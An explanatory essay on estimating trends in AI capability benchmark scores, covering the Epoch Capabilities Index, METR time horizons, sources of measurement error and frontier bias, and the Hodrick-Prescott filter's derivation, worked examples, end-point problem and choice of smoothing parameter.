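# Separating trend from noise in AI capability benchmark time series

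## What a series of AI benchmark scores contains

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run new models on it and publish a score, usually the percentage of tasks done correctly. The scores form a time series when arranged by model release date. People use this series to judge how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has changed. But scores also move for reasons unrelated to progress. A model may have a lucky run, a tester may switch to better software, or some of the answer keys may be wrong. Separating trend from noise means estimating how much of the movement is lasting progress.

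The usual starting point is one line of algebra:

y_t = τ_t + ε_t

The score at date t, y_t, consists of a trend, τ_t, and noise, ε_t. The trend is the part that a stated method treats as lasting progress, and the noise is the part that does not reflect what the model can do. Neither can be observed directly, so every split between them rests on assumptions, usually that the trend's slope changes slowly and that the size of the noise stays constant. The Hodrick-Prescott filter, a method from economics, uses such assumptions to draw a smooth curve through a series.

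National output suits this kind of analysis fairly well because a statistical office publishes one figure per quarter for the same economy. AI scores suit it less well, partly because they arrive at irregular dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a table of record-setting models. In that table, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) held the record for fifty weeks until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it, whereas Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for sixteen days in the spring of 2025.

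Each date also has a different model, which testers usually measure only once. A point below the trend may therefore reflect a bad measurement or a weaker model, and the equation above has no term for a weaker model. For example, GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025 and rated 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, two months after OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7. Their uncertainty ranges do not overlap, so noise is a poor explanation. GPT-4.5 was a different kind of model, without o1's training to reason at length before answering.

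A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) sets the threshold at scores above 90% and measures the loss of discrimination by the spread of scores among models of the same period, which shrinks towards zero. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Testers then switch to harder benchmarks and stop using the old ones. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, only 42% of the cells contain a score. The general-knowledge test MMLU has scores for 77% of the models, and the newer programming test SWE-bench Verified has scores for 21%. Because no single benchmark gives a long series, a long series has to combine several benchmarks.

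### Building a long series

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It relies on overlap: if one model took an old test and a middling one, and another took the middling test and a new one, the middling test links the two models even though they share nothing else. The link takes the form of an equation borrowed from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory:

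expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and the puzzle test ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark separates similar models more clearly but saturates sooner.

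The fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the table of scores. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores alone do not fix the scale, because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by some factor and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI's current version uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. Neither version uses release dates, so a straight line of ECI against time does not come from an assumption of steady progress in the fit.

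The fit assumes that one number can describe a model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. A different mix of benchmarks could reverse the order of the two models. The weighting is also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even if the models' answers stayed the same.

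METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, builds its long series differently. It takes tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and β the steepness of the curve. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and it crosses 50% at t = h. That h is the model's 50% time horizon. Other success rates come off the same curve. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. It reaches 80% where β × (log h − log t) equals 1.39, which is 2.3 doublings below an hour, or about 12 minutes.

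The two equations have the same form, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing how long its tasks take, while difficulty in the ECI is estimated from the scores. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks for anyone comparing the two series today, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the ECI's inputs.

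### Percentages, logits and logarithms

Whether progress looks like a straight line depends on what the vertical axis measures. The table shows an imaginary series of models whose capability rises by exactly 7 ECI points every half-year, scored on a benchmark with the difficulty and slope of ARC-AGI. It also shows the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the logistic curve into a straight line. The last column gives a time horizon, assumed to start at 10 minutes and double for every 5 ECI points, the rough rate that Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives for the time of the index's launch.

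| Months | ECI | Score | Logit | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131.4 | 5% | −2.9 | 10 min |
| 6 | 138.4 | 19% | −1.5 | 26 min |
| 12 | 145.4 | 50% | 0 | 70 min |
| 18 | 152.4 | 81% | 1.5 | 184 min |
| 24 | 159.4 | 95% | 2.9 | 485 min |

All of these columns describe the same models, but the trend looks different in each unit. In percentages, progress speeds up and then slows almost to a stop. It is exponential in minutes and linear in logits or in the logarithm of the minutes. A smooth trend fitted to the percentages will show an acceleration in the first year and a slowdown in the second, both of which come from the shape of the logistic curve.

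Real benchmarks show the same problem, but less neatly. Krakauer fitted three kinds of curve to the best score so far on each of five benchmarks and kept the one with the lowest AIC, a measure of misfit that adds a penalty for extra parameters. This was a logistic curve for MMLU and the science test GPQA Diamond, and a straight line for the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. For the programming test HumanEval, it was a lopsided S-curve with a ceiling of 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. Each fit uses seven to ten data points. The logistic curve has a clearly lower AIC than the straight line for GPQA Diamond (16.7 against 29.6), while the straight line's is clearly lower for MATH (36.0 against 43.5). On the other three benchmarks, the AICs of these two curves are within about a point of each other; for MMLU they are 25.9 for the logistic curve and 27.0 for the straight line.

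Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a change of slope means faster or slower progress. This assumes that a logistic curve is the right link between capability and score, and that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark once shifted and stretched. Another S-shaped curve would leave the ranking of models much the same but change the gaps between them, which determine whether a trend is straight or bent. It is therefore reasonable to name the scale along with the trend, as in "linear in ECI" or "exponential in minutes", because a claim like "AI progress is linear" can't be checked without one.

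### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some of the error in a score comes from the finite number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), assuming the questions are a random sample from a large pool. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.4 points with the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU. This error shrinks when scores are averaged over more questions and benchmarks. Part of it also cancels when two models are compared on the same questions, because a set that happens to be easy is easy for both.

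A model's score on the same questions also varies somewhat from run to run, because language models generate text partly at random. Testers who can do several runs take the mean, which reduces this variation.

Differences in prompts, settings and agent software (or scaffolds, the programs around models that let them use tools and work in many steps) are harder to deal with. In Epoch AI's records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a set of mock mathematics-olympiad problems when it answered directly, and 78% with a budget for long reasoning. The estimated ECI of the two settings differed by 4.4 points, about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Such differences don't average out over many models, as they would if testers chose settings haphazardly, because scaffolds improve over time and later models tend to have better ones. The error therefore also has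 a trend. Ho and colleagues note that in much of the data Epoch AI collects from outside sources, different models ran in different scaffolds on the same benchmark.

Faulty items, meaning questions with a wrong answer key or no right answer, cap the score a model can reach. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the error rate was 43% in the easier tiers and 40% in the top one. A model that solved every sound problem in the easier tiers would have scored 57%. Epoch AI corrects for this by rescaling, so that 57% counts as 100% and 40% as 70%. The correction removes the cap, but it also enlarges every other error in the score by a factor of 1.75, and it requires a count of the faulty items. Adding more questions of the same quality would not raise the cap. The problem does not appear to be rare. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report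 that of four benchmarks on which Epoch AI had just reached a verdict, one passed and three were flawed. Too little had been published about another four to reach a verdict.

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. It only raises scores, so it cannot average out, and it probably gets worse the longer a benchmark has been public. Deliberate tuning towards a benchmark has the same effect. Epoch AI concedes that the ECI overrates some models for this reason, and says there is some evidence of more aggressive tuning among open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers may also publish only their flattering results. Using scores from testers who publish whatever they find is a partial remedy, and Epoch AI relies on its own runs and on independent leaderboards where it can.

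The last source of error is the index itself. All scores are fitted jointly, so a new score can change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. The set of benchmarks also changes. It grew from 41 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, to 59 by September. The method changes too, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced the present fit. Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's bulletin of October 2026. The shifts can be larger for older and weaker models. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, had 99.9 in an early edition and 93.9 in the edition of September 2026. Such revisions move many points together, so joining last year's download to this year's new entries may create a jump that does not reflect any change in capability.

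Even the errors that average out vary in size along the series. In Epoch AI's fit, a benchmark's noise is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. But the curve relating ECI to score is so flat near the top that a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in the ECI. With ARC-AGI's slope and an assumed but ordinary standard deviation of 10 percentage points at the middle of the curve, a single score of 50% determines a model's ECI to within about 1.9 points, a score of 90% to within 3.2, and a score of 99% to within nearly 10.

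The published 90% intervals also vary in width. The interval is 9 points wide for GPT-4, 3 for o1 and 6 for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026. This is partly because Epoch AI treats the scores of its two anchor models as exact, so the intervals tend to widen for models that score further from the anchors. A method that assumes constant noise will give too much weight to the scores at the ends of this series.

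### The frontier series and its upward bias

Most analysts fit a trend only to the frontier series, which is the best score reached by any model up to each date. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their flagships, so a trend fitted to all models would mix advances in the technology with changes in the make-up of the market. Using the running maximum also excludes models like GPT-4.5 that did not beat the best earlier score.

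Using the highest measured score to track the frontier introduces an upward bias, because the model with that score is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose five models are equal in ability, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 2 points. The largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.16, so the best of the five scores will be 2.3 points too high on average. With ten such models, the largest draw averages 1.54, and the best score will be 3.1 points too high on average. Going from five models to ten therefore raises the measured frontier by 0.8 points on average, even though all the models are equally able.

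These numbers are close to the real case. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, four models released between April and July score within a point and a half of one another: GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. Their 90% intervals extend about 3 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 2, so which of them holds the record is largely a matter of chance. The calculation overstates the bias somewhat, because errors in the ECI are partly shared by all models, and a shared error does not change their ranking. The bias is also smaller when one model scores well above the rest.

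This effect matters more over shorter windows. If the trend is 14 points a year, the 0.8 extra points from a doubling in the number of competitors equal about a twentieth of one year's progress, but a third of two months' progress. A claim that progress sped up last quarter is therefore much more vulnerable to this effect than a claim about three years.

The running maximum also cannot fall. A score that is too low disappears from the series, but one that is too high stays until another score beats it, which inflates the maximum at first and then makes the next advance look small. Epoch AI also selects at an earlier stage. When a model has scores at several settings, the ECI takes the highest on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That aim is sensible, but it gives a developer that offers six settings six chances to get a high score by luck.

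### Four kinds of series

Statisticians sort series by what happens after a surprise, and the right way to remove a trend depends on the sort.

A series is stationary if its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given time apart do not change over time. For example, if a tester ran one unchanged model on one benchmark every Monday with the same settings, the scores would scatter around a constant level, and a high score one week would not make a high score the next month more likely.

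A trend-stationary series is a fixed trend plus a stationary remainder, for instance y_t = a + bt + e_t. Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier since September 2024 as advancing linearly by 14 points a year. If that line is fixed, an unusually strong release puts the series above it only temporarily, and gains in the following months should be smaller until the series returns to the line.

In a random walk with drift, each value is the previous one plus a random step, y_t = y_{t−1} + b + u_t, where b is the average change, or drift, and u_t is a random shock. Each shock permanently shifts the level of the series. For example, if a company finds a better way to train its models and all its later models inherit the improvement, its scores jump and then keep rising from the new level at the old pace.

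The slope may also change over time, with each period's rate of progress equal to the last one's plus a random change: τ_t = τ_{t−1} + s_{t−1}, with s_t = s_{t−1} + v_t. Ho and colleagues mention two possible causes of such changes in AI progress, a slowdown in the growth of computing power for training and a speed-up from AI systems that help with AI research. Either would alter the pace for years. The Hodrick-Prescott filter is best suited to this kind of trend.

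These descriptions can lead to different forecasts. If a new model scores 3 points above the old trend line, and measurement error is not the cause, the effect on a two-year forecast depends on the type of series. If the series is trend-stationary and the departure has time to fade, the forecast does not change. If it is a random walk, the forecast rises by 3 points. If the slope varies randomly over time, the forecast rises by more than 3 points, because part of the surprise is treated as faster progress. With a long record, one could test which description fits. The frontier in Epoch AI's September table has thirteen record-setters from the 21 months after reasoning models first appeared, and over such a short period a fixed line with some noise and a random walk with drift look very much alike.

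## How the Hodrick-Prescott filter works

The Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter needs equally spaced observations and has a single setting, λ, which determines how heavily it penalises bends in the curve it fits. The filter is named after two economists, but actuaries had a nearly identical method almost sixty years earlier.

### From mortality tables to business cycles

A life insurer needs a table of death rates by age. The raw rates come from a limited number of deaths, so they fluctuate from one age to the next, although the true risk presumably changes smoothly. Actuaries call smoothing such a table graduation. In 1923 the mathematician Edmund Whittaker turned it into a problem in probability. His paper *On a New Method of Graduation* combined the observed rates with a prior belief that the true rates form a smooth series, and showed that the most probable curve minimises a weighted sum of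 two quantities. One is the squared distance between the curve and the data, which he called fidelity. The other measures roughness by the curve's third differences, which are zero for any parabola.

Whittaker set the balance between smoothness and fidelity to the data by trial and error, and he saw this freedom as an advantage of the method. He tried the method on the death rates of women aged 50 to 59 who held government annuities. At the smoothest setting, the gaps between the raw and smoothed rates added up to 1,563 in the units of his table. When he gave more weight to fidelity, the total fell to 996 and the curve became bumpier.

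The version that economists use penalises second differences, which are zero for any straight line. Schlicht (2004), in *Estimating the Smoothing Parameter in the So-Called Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, credits this version to a 1961 article by C. E. V. Leser. Phillips and Shi (2019) write in *Boosting* that Leser valued the penalty because it produces "quasi-linear" trends, which are nearly straight over short stretches but can bend over long ones.

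Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott circulated their paper *Postwar U.S. Business Cycles* in 1981, and a journal published it in 1997. They wanted to know which parts of the American economy rise and fall together over a business cycle. They first had to remove long-run growth, because it makes output, consumption and investment rise together regardless of the cycle. They couldn't use a straight line for the trend because the growth rate had changed over time. Labour productivity had grown by 4.2% a year in 1947–53, 2.6% in 1953–68 and only 1.4% in 1968–73. They also didn't think economists knew enough about growth to write down a full probability model of it, so they assumed only that it varies smoothly. After they removed the trend, hours worked moved closely with output (a correlation of 0.85), output per hour hardly did (0.10), and investment swung almost three times as widely as output.

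Hodrick and Prescott were interested in what remains after removing the trend, whereas people who study AI progress mostly want the trend itself. The remainder in their data reflects real changes, such as the fall in output during a recession, rather than measurement error. The filter separates slow movements from fast ones, whatever their cause. If several companies release weak models in the same few months, the remainder will include that real dip along with the effects of lucky runs and faulty answer keys.

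### The problem and its solution

For n observations y_1 to y_n, the filter chooses the trend values τ_1 to τ_n that minimise

Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ(τ_{t+1} − 2τ_t + τ_{t−1})²

The first sum adds up the squared distances between data and trend over all n dates. The second sum covers every date except the first and last. The expression in its brackets equals (τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1}), which is the change in the trend's slope at date t. If the trend rises by 3 points in one quarter and by 5 in the next, the change in slope is 2.

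The smoothing parameter λ sets how heavily the filter penalizes changes in the trend's slope. With λ = 100, a change in slope of 1 point adds as much to the total as missing one observation by 10 points. Because the second sum squares the changes, ten changes of 0.1 together add a tenth as much as one change of 1. The filter therefore spreads a change of pace over many dates, and its trend curves gradually even where the data turn sharply.

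With λ = 0, there is no penalty for changes in slope, so the trend runs through every observation. As λ grows without limit, the penalty forces changes in slope toward zero, and the trend approaches the straight line from an ordinary least-squares regression on time, because that is the straight line that minimizes the first sum.

The solution takes one line of matrix algebra. Let y and τ be columns holding the n observations and the n trend values. Let D be a matrix with n − 2 rows, each containing the numbers 1, −2, 1 in successive positions and zeros elsewhere, so that Dτ lists the changes in slope. The quantity to minimise is then (y − τ)′(y − τ) + λ(Dτ)′(Dτ), where the prime mark means that rows and columns change places. Setting its derivative to zero gives (I + λD′D)τ = y, and therefore

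τ = (I + λD′D)⁻¹y

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Schlicht notes that the matrix in brackets always has an inverse, so each λ gives exactly one solution.

This formula makes every trend value a weighted average of all the observations. The weights add up to one and depend on λ, the length of the series and the position of the date, but not on the data. The filter therefore has no protection against outliers, because a wildly wrong score gets the same weight as an accurate one in the same position. The formula also makes the remainders, y_t − τ_t, add up to zero and have no straight-line trend. Whittaker proved the corresponding result for his version. Finding that the remainders average zero is therefore no evidence that the trend is right.

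### Three observations by hand

Take y = (10, 16, 16). The series rises by 6 and then by 0, so its slope changes by −6. D has just one row, (1, −2, 1), and for λ = 1 the equations (I + D′D)τ = y are

2τ_1 − 2τ_2 + τ_3 = 10

−2τ_1 + 5τ_2 − 2τ_3 = 16

τ_1 − 2τ_2 + 2τ_3 = 16

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Successive one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter with incremental filtering algorithm for nonlinear economic time series*, give the inverse of the three-point matrix for any λ. With λ = 1, all its entries are sevenths:

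τ_1 = (6 × 10 + 2 × 16 − 1 × 16) / 7 = 10.86

τ_2 = (2 × 10 + 3 × 16 + 2 × 16) / 7 = 14.29

τ_3 = (−1 × 10 + 2 × 16 + 6 × 16) / 7 = 16.86

The same inverse gives the trend for other values of λ.

| λ | Trend | Change in slope | Squared distances | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 16, 16 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.38, 15.25, 16.38 | −3.75 | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 10.86, 14.29, 16.86 | −0.86 | 4.41 | 0.73 |
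| 10 | 10.98, 14.03, 16.98 | −0.10 | 5.80 | 0.10 |
| very large | 11, 14, 17 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With three points, the filter divides the change in slope by 1 + 6λ, so λ = 1 removes six-sevenths of the change. Longer series need a much larger λ for a comparable effect because the filter can spread the change over more dates. The table also shows that estimates of recent growth can depend strongly on λ. Between the second and third dates, the data do not rise, but the trend rises by 1.1 with λ = 0.1, by 2.6 with λ = 1, and by 3 when λ is very large.

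### When the filter gives the best estimate

The HP filter is the best possible way to estimate the trend under one particular model, the last of the four described above. In that model, the slope of the trend takes a random step v_t at each date, and measurement noise ε_t is added. Poloni and Sbrana (2015), in *Multivariate trend-cycle extraction with the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, set out the model's assumptions about these shocks. The noise and the slope changes are each independent from one date to the next, with constant variances σ_ε² and σ_v², and are independent of each other.

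If the shocks also follow a normal distribution, the filter's formula comes straight out of the model. A trend is more probable the smaller the noise and the slope changes that it implies, each measured against its usual size. The most probable trend therefore minimises Σε_t²/σ_ε² + Σv_t²/σ_v². Multiplying by σ_ε² turns this into the HP filter's objective, with

λ = σ_ε² / σ_v²

λ should equal the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the slope changes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the slope typically changes by 0.2 points per period, λ should be (2 / 0.2)² = 100. Schlicht proves that, with this λ, the filter gives exactly the expected trend given the data, even in a short series, if the noise and slope changes are normally distributed. If they aren't, the filter still gives the most accurate estimate that a weighted average of the data can provide.

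Hodrick and Prescott used this model to guide their choice of λ, but acknowledged that its conditions do not hold. Econometrician James Hamilton's VoxEU column *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter* calls the model a very special case, because it requires both the departures from trend and the changes in slope to be unpredictable from the past.

Persistent noise violates the first of these conditions. A recession lasts several quarters, and an outdated scaffold can lower the scores of every model that a tester runs during a year. The filter cannot account for a shared cause behind several low points in a row, so it treats part of the dip as a slowdown and bends the trend down.

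The model also rules out jumps in level. The random steps affect only the slope, so the trend reaches a new level only by changing its slope and later changing it back. Suppose a series jumps permanently by 10 points in a single quarter and otherwise stays flat. With λ at 1,600, the value Hodrick and Prescott chose for quarterly data, their formula for the filter's weights in the middle of a long series implies that the trend has already risen by 1.4 points two years before the jump and by 3.1 points one year before. Anyone looking at the trend alone would see years of accelerating progress instead of one sudden step. The model suits a random walk with drift even less, because the level of such a series takes a permanent random step at every date.

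Under the model, all slope changes come from one distribution with a fixed variance, so abrupt changes are possible but improbable. A single large change in slope after years of small ones will therefore look gradual in the trend.

Two further assumptions are about the data. The first is that every observation is equally precise, which the scores in the ECI are not. Whittaker assumed it too, but suggested smoothing the logarithm or some other function of the data if that would even out the precision. The second is that observations come at regular intervals. According to its manual page, the *tsfilter hp* command in the statistics program Stata requires a sample without gaps. Whittaker pointed out that the penalty can be adapted to irregular dates with divided differences, which account for the time between observations. An analyst could also make a monthly series of AI scores by carrying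 the current record forward until a new model beats it, but one lucky score would then appear in several consecutive months, so the errors would no longer be independent.

### Why the latest trend values change

The filter penalizes the trend much less for following the last observation than for following one in the middle of the series. If one trend value in the middle moves up by 1 point while its neighbours stay put, the slope changes at three dates, by 1, −2 and 1, and the squares of these changes sum to 6. If the last trend value moves up by 1 point, the slope changes at only one date, and the sum of squares is 1. These sums are the coefficients of λ on the diagonal of the matrix I + λD′D, where the entry is 1 + 6λ for dates in the middle and 1 + λ for the last one.

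In the three-point example, the middle trend value gives weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 to the three observations, so it draws equally on the past and the future. The last trend value has no later observation to draw on, and it gives a weight of 6/7 to its own observation, 2/7 to the one before and −1/7 to the first. The last weight is negative because the filter partly extrapolates a line, and a lower starting point makes that line steeper, so it ends higher. If a measurement error made the last observation 7 points too high, the last trend value would be 6 points too high. The same error in the middle observation would raise the middle trend value by only 3 points.

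In a long quarterly series with λ = 1,600, a trend value in the middle has 5.6% of its weight on its own observation and 3.2% on each of the observations two years before and after. Weights become slightly negative beyond about five years. A formula in Poloni and Sbrana implies that the last trend value has 20% of its weight on the last observation. According to Schlicht, if the model is true and λ is right, the variance of the error in a trend value equals σ_ε² times the weight on its own observation. The standard error is then 0.24σ_ε in the middle and 0.45σ_ε at the end. Even in this ideal case, the latest trend value is nearly twice as uncertain because there are no later data yet to help estimate it.

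When later data arrive, they change the trend values already calculated. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the change. It is proportional to the gap between the new observation and the point where the old trend would have been if it had continued in a straight line. In the three-point example with λ = 1, the trend rises by 2.57 in its last step, so its continuation is 16.86 + 2.57 = 19.43. If the fourth observation is 19.43, the first three trend values stay exactly where they were. If it is different, they all move:

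| Fourth observation | Third trend value | Trend growth from second to third date |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 16.86 | 2.57 |
| 16 | 15.82 | 1.64 |
| 22 | 17.64 | 3.27 |

The first three observations are the same in every row, yet the estimated growth between the second and third dates is twice as high when the fourth observation is 22 as when it is 16. This is the end-point problem, and it affects the slope at the end of the series at least as much as the level. This matters because whether progress has sped up is a question about the slope.

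Whittaker's method, like the HP filter, gives a trend value for every date, but the values near the ends of a series are less reliable than the rest. A chart of the trend does not show this difference unless someone adds error bands. When Whittaker claimed that his method had "no difficulty near the beginning and end" of a series, he was comparing it with Spencer's formula, a moving average popular among actuaries that gives no values for the first ten and last ten dates.

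Some analysts avoid revisions with a one-sided filter. They rerun the HP filter each time an observation arrives and keep only the newest trend value, so later data never change the published values. Liu and colleagues prefer this approach, along with their own repeated version of it. In their charts of the S&P 500 and the Shanghai stock index, the one-sided trends show most recessions, while the ordinary HP trend smooths over them. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since any curve that stays closer to the data will show more of the dips, including those due to noise. A one-sided trend also consists entirely of end-point estimates, so it has their larger error at every date. It is useful for reconstructing what an analyst could have known at the time, but less reliable for estimating what actually happened.

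### Moving averages and exponential smoothing

A centred moving average replaces each observation with the mean of itself and its m neighbours on either side. It leaves a straight line unchanged and divides the variance of independent noise by 2m + 1. But it has no values for the last m dates. It also gives full weight to an observation m dates away and none to one m + 1 dates away, so an outlier shifts the average abruptly when it enters the window and again when it leaves. In the middle of a long series, the HP filter is also close to a two-sided moving average, as Hodrick and Prescott point out, but its weights fall off gradually.

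A trailing moving average is the mean of the latest k observations. It has a value for the latest date, but on a rising series this value is too low because the observations are on average (k − 1)/2 periods old. For a monthly index that rises steadily by 14 points a year, as the ECI frontier has done recently, a trailing twelve-month average is 6.4 points too low.

Exponential smoothing also uses only past and present data, but with weights that shrink by a constant factor. It needs just one number from the past, the previous smoothed value m_{t−1}:

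m_t = αy_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1}

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α gives a smoother result. With α = 0.2, the latest observation has a weight of 20%, the one before 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. This method also lags. On a series that rises by b per period, the smoothed value eventually settles b(1 − α)/α below the true level, which is 4.7 points for the same monthly index. Simple exponential smoothing suits series that wander up and down without a lasting direction, which does not describe AI scores well.

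Holt's method, named after the economist Charles Holt, removes the lag by keeping a running estimate b_t of the slope:

m_t = αy_t + (1 − α)(m_{t−1} + b_{t−1})

b_t = β(m_t − m_{t−1}) + (1 − β)b_{t−1}

The second parameter, β, sets how quickly the slope estimate responds to new data. Holt's method is closely linked to the HP filter, because the model under which the filter is optimal also leads to Holt's equations if only past and present data are available. In a long series, Holt's method with α = 0.20 and β = 0.11 gives practically the same latest trend value as the HP filter with λ = 1,600. However, the HP filter recalculates earlier trend values as later data arrive, while Holt's method leaves them unchanged.

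## How much to smooth: the case of US output

Much of the argument about λ concerns one series, quarterly US output. It has more than 300 observations since 1947, and its recessions have official dates. Proposals for λ on quarterly economic data still range from below 1 to almost 19,000, largely because economists disagree about what should count as noise.

### The judgement behind 1,600

Hodrick and Prescott chose 1,600 by judgement. Hodrick (2020), in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, quotes their reasoning. They regarded a 5% departure of output from its trend as moderately large, and a change of one-eighth of 1% in the growth rate within a quarter as equally so. If these figures are the standard deviations of the noise and of the slope changes, then the ratio of the variances is

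λ = (5 ÷ 1/8)² = 40² = 1,600

One-eighth of a point per quarter is half a point per year, such as a change in trend growth from 3% to 3.5%. If a change twice that size is considered just as ordinary, λ is 400, and if a change half that size is, λ is 6,400. Hodrick and Prescott reported that the size and persistence of output's departures from trend change little across this range. That suggests the choice of λ matters little for averages over the whole post-war period, but it doesn't settle how much the trend's latest growth rate depends on λ.

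According to Hodrick, Milton Friedman refereed the paper for the journal that eventually published it, and recommended rejecting it because it was "measurement without theory".

### Monthly, half-yearly and yearly data

The value of 1,600 applies only to quarterly data. For other frequencies, most economists scale λ with the fourth power of the frequency of observation, a rule that Morten Ravn and Harald Uhlig published in 2002 (restated in Franke, Kukacka and Sacht, 2024, *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*).

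The fourth power comes from the penalty. If an analyst records a smooth curve every k quarters instead of every quarter, its slope per period is k times as large, and the change in slope from one period to the next is k² times as large. The penalty squares these changes, so each of its terms is k⁴ times as large. The number of terms falls by about the same factor in both of the filter's sums, so dividing λ by k⁴ restores the balance between them.

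| Data | Calculation | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1,600 × 3⁴ | 129,600 |
| Quarterly | | 1,600 |
| Half-yearly | 1,600 ÷ 2⁴ | 100 |
| Yearly | 1,600 ÷ 4⁴ | 6.25 |

Some studies don't follow the fourth-power rule. Phillips and Shi's *Boosting* re-examines one that used λ = 100 on yearly data for output and unemployment in 20 countries. Under the rule, this is equivalent to λ = 25,600 on quarterly data, which produces a much straighter trend than the usual setting.

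### λ as a cut-off

The effect of λ is easiest to see on a regular wave that takes P quarters from one peak to the next. The changes in slope of such a wave form the same wave multiplied by −4 sin²(π/P). The filter's equation, (I + λD′D)τ = y, applies this operation twice. Away from the ends of the series, therefore,

share of the wave in the trend = 1 / (1 + 16λ sin⁴(π/P))

The trend includes almost all of a long wave, hardly any of a short one, and half of a wave that lasts about 2π × λ^(1/4) periods. For λ = 1,600, that length is 39.7 quarters, or just under ten years.

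| λ (quarterly data) | Length of wave split evenly | Share of a 4-year wave in the trend | Share of an 8-year wave in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 98% | almost 100% |
| 400 | 7.0 years | 10% | 63% |
| 1,600 | 9.9 years | 3% | 30% |
| 6,400 | 14.0 years | 1% | 10% |
| 18,736 | 18.4 years | 0.2% | 3% |

The cut-off period grows with the fourth root of λ, so doubling the period takes a λ 16 times as large. The cut-off is also gradual. At the standard setting, nearly a third of an eight-year wave stays in the trend.

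Economists often define business cycles as fluctuations lasting between six quarters and eight years. Marianne Baxter and Robert King designed a filter that isolates this band. Hodrick found a correlation of 0.963 between the cycle from their filter and the cycle from the HP filter with λ = 1,600, using American output from 1947 to 2019. Using the conventional λ therefore amounts to deciding that anything shorter than about eight years is mostly cycle, a decision based on a century of research into recessions.

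### Estimating λ from the data

If the model behind the filter were true, an analyst could estimate the two standard deviations instead of guessing them. Hamilton did this for a range of economic series in a 2018 paper with the same title as his VoxEU column. He used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable.

The procedure starts from trial values for the variance of the noise and the variance of the slope changes. An algorithm called the Kalman filter then goes through the series and forecasts each observation from the earlier ones. At each date it gives a forecast error, e_t, and the variance that this error should have under the trial values, F_t. The log-likelihood is

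−½ Σ (ln(2πF_t) + e_t² / F_t)

The total falls if a trial variance is too small, because the errors then look improbably large, or too large, because the logarithm term then grows. The computer adjusts both variances to maximize the total, and their ratio is the estimate of λ.

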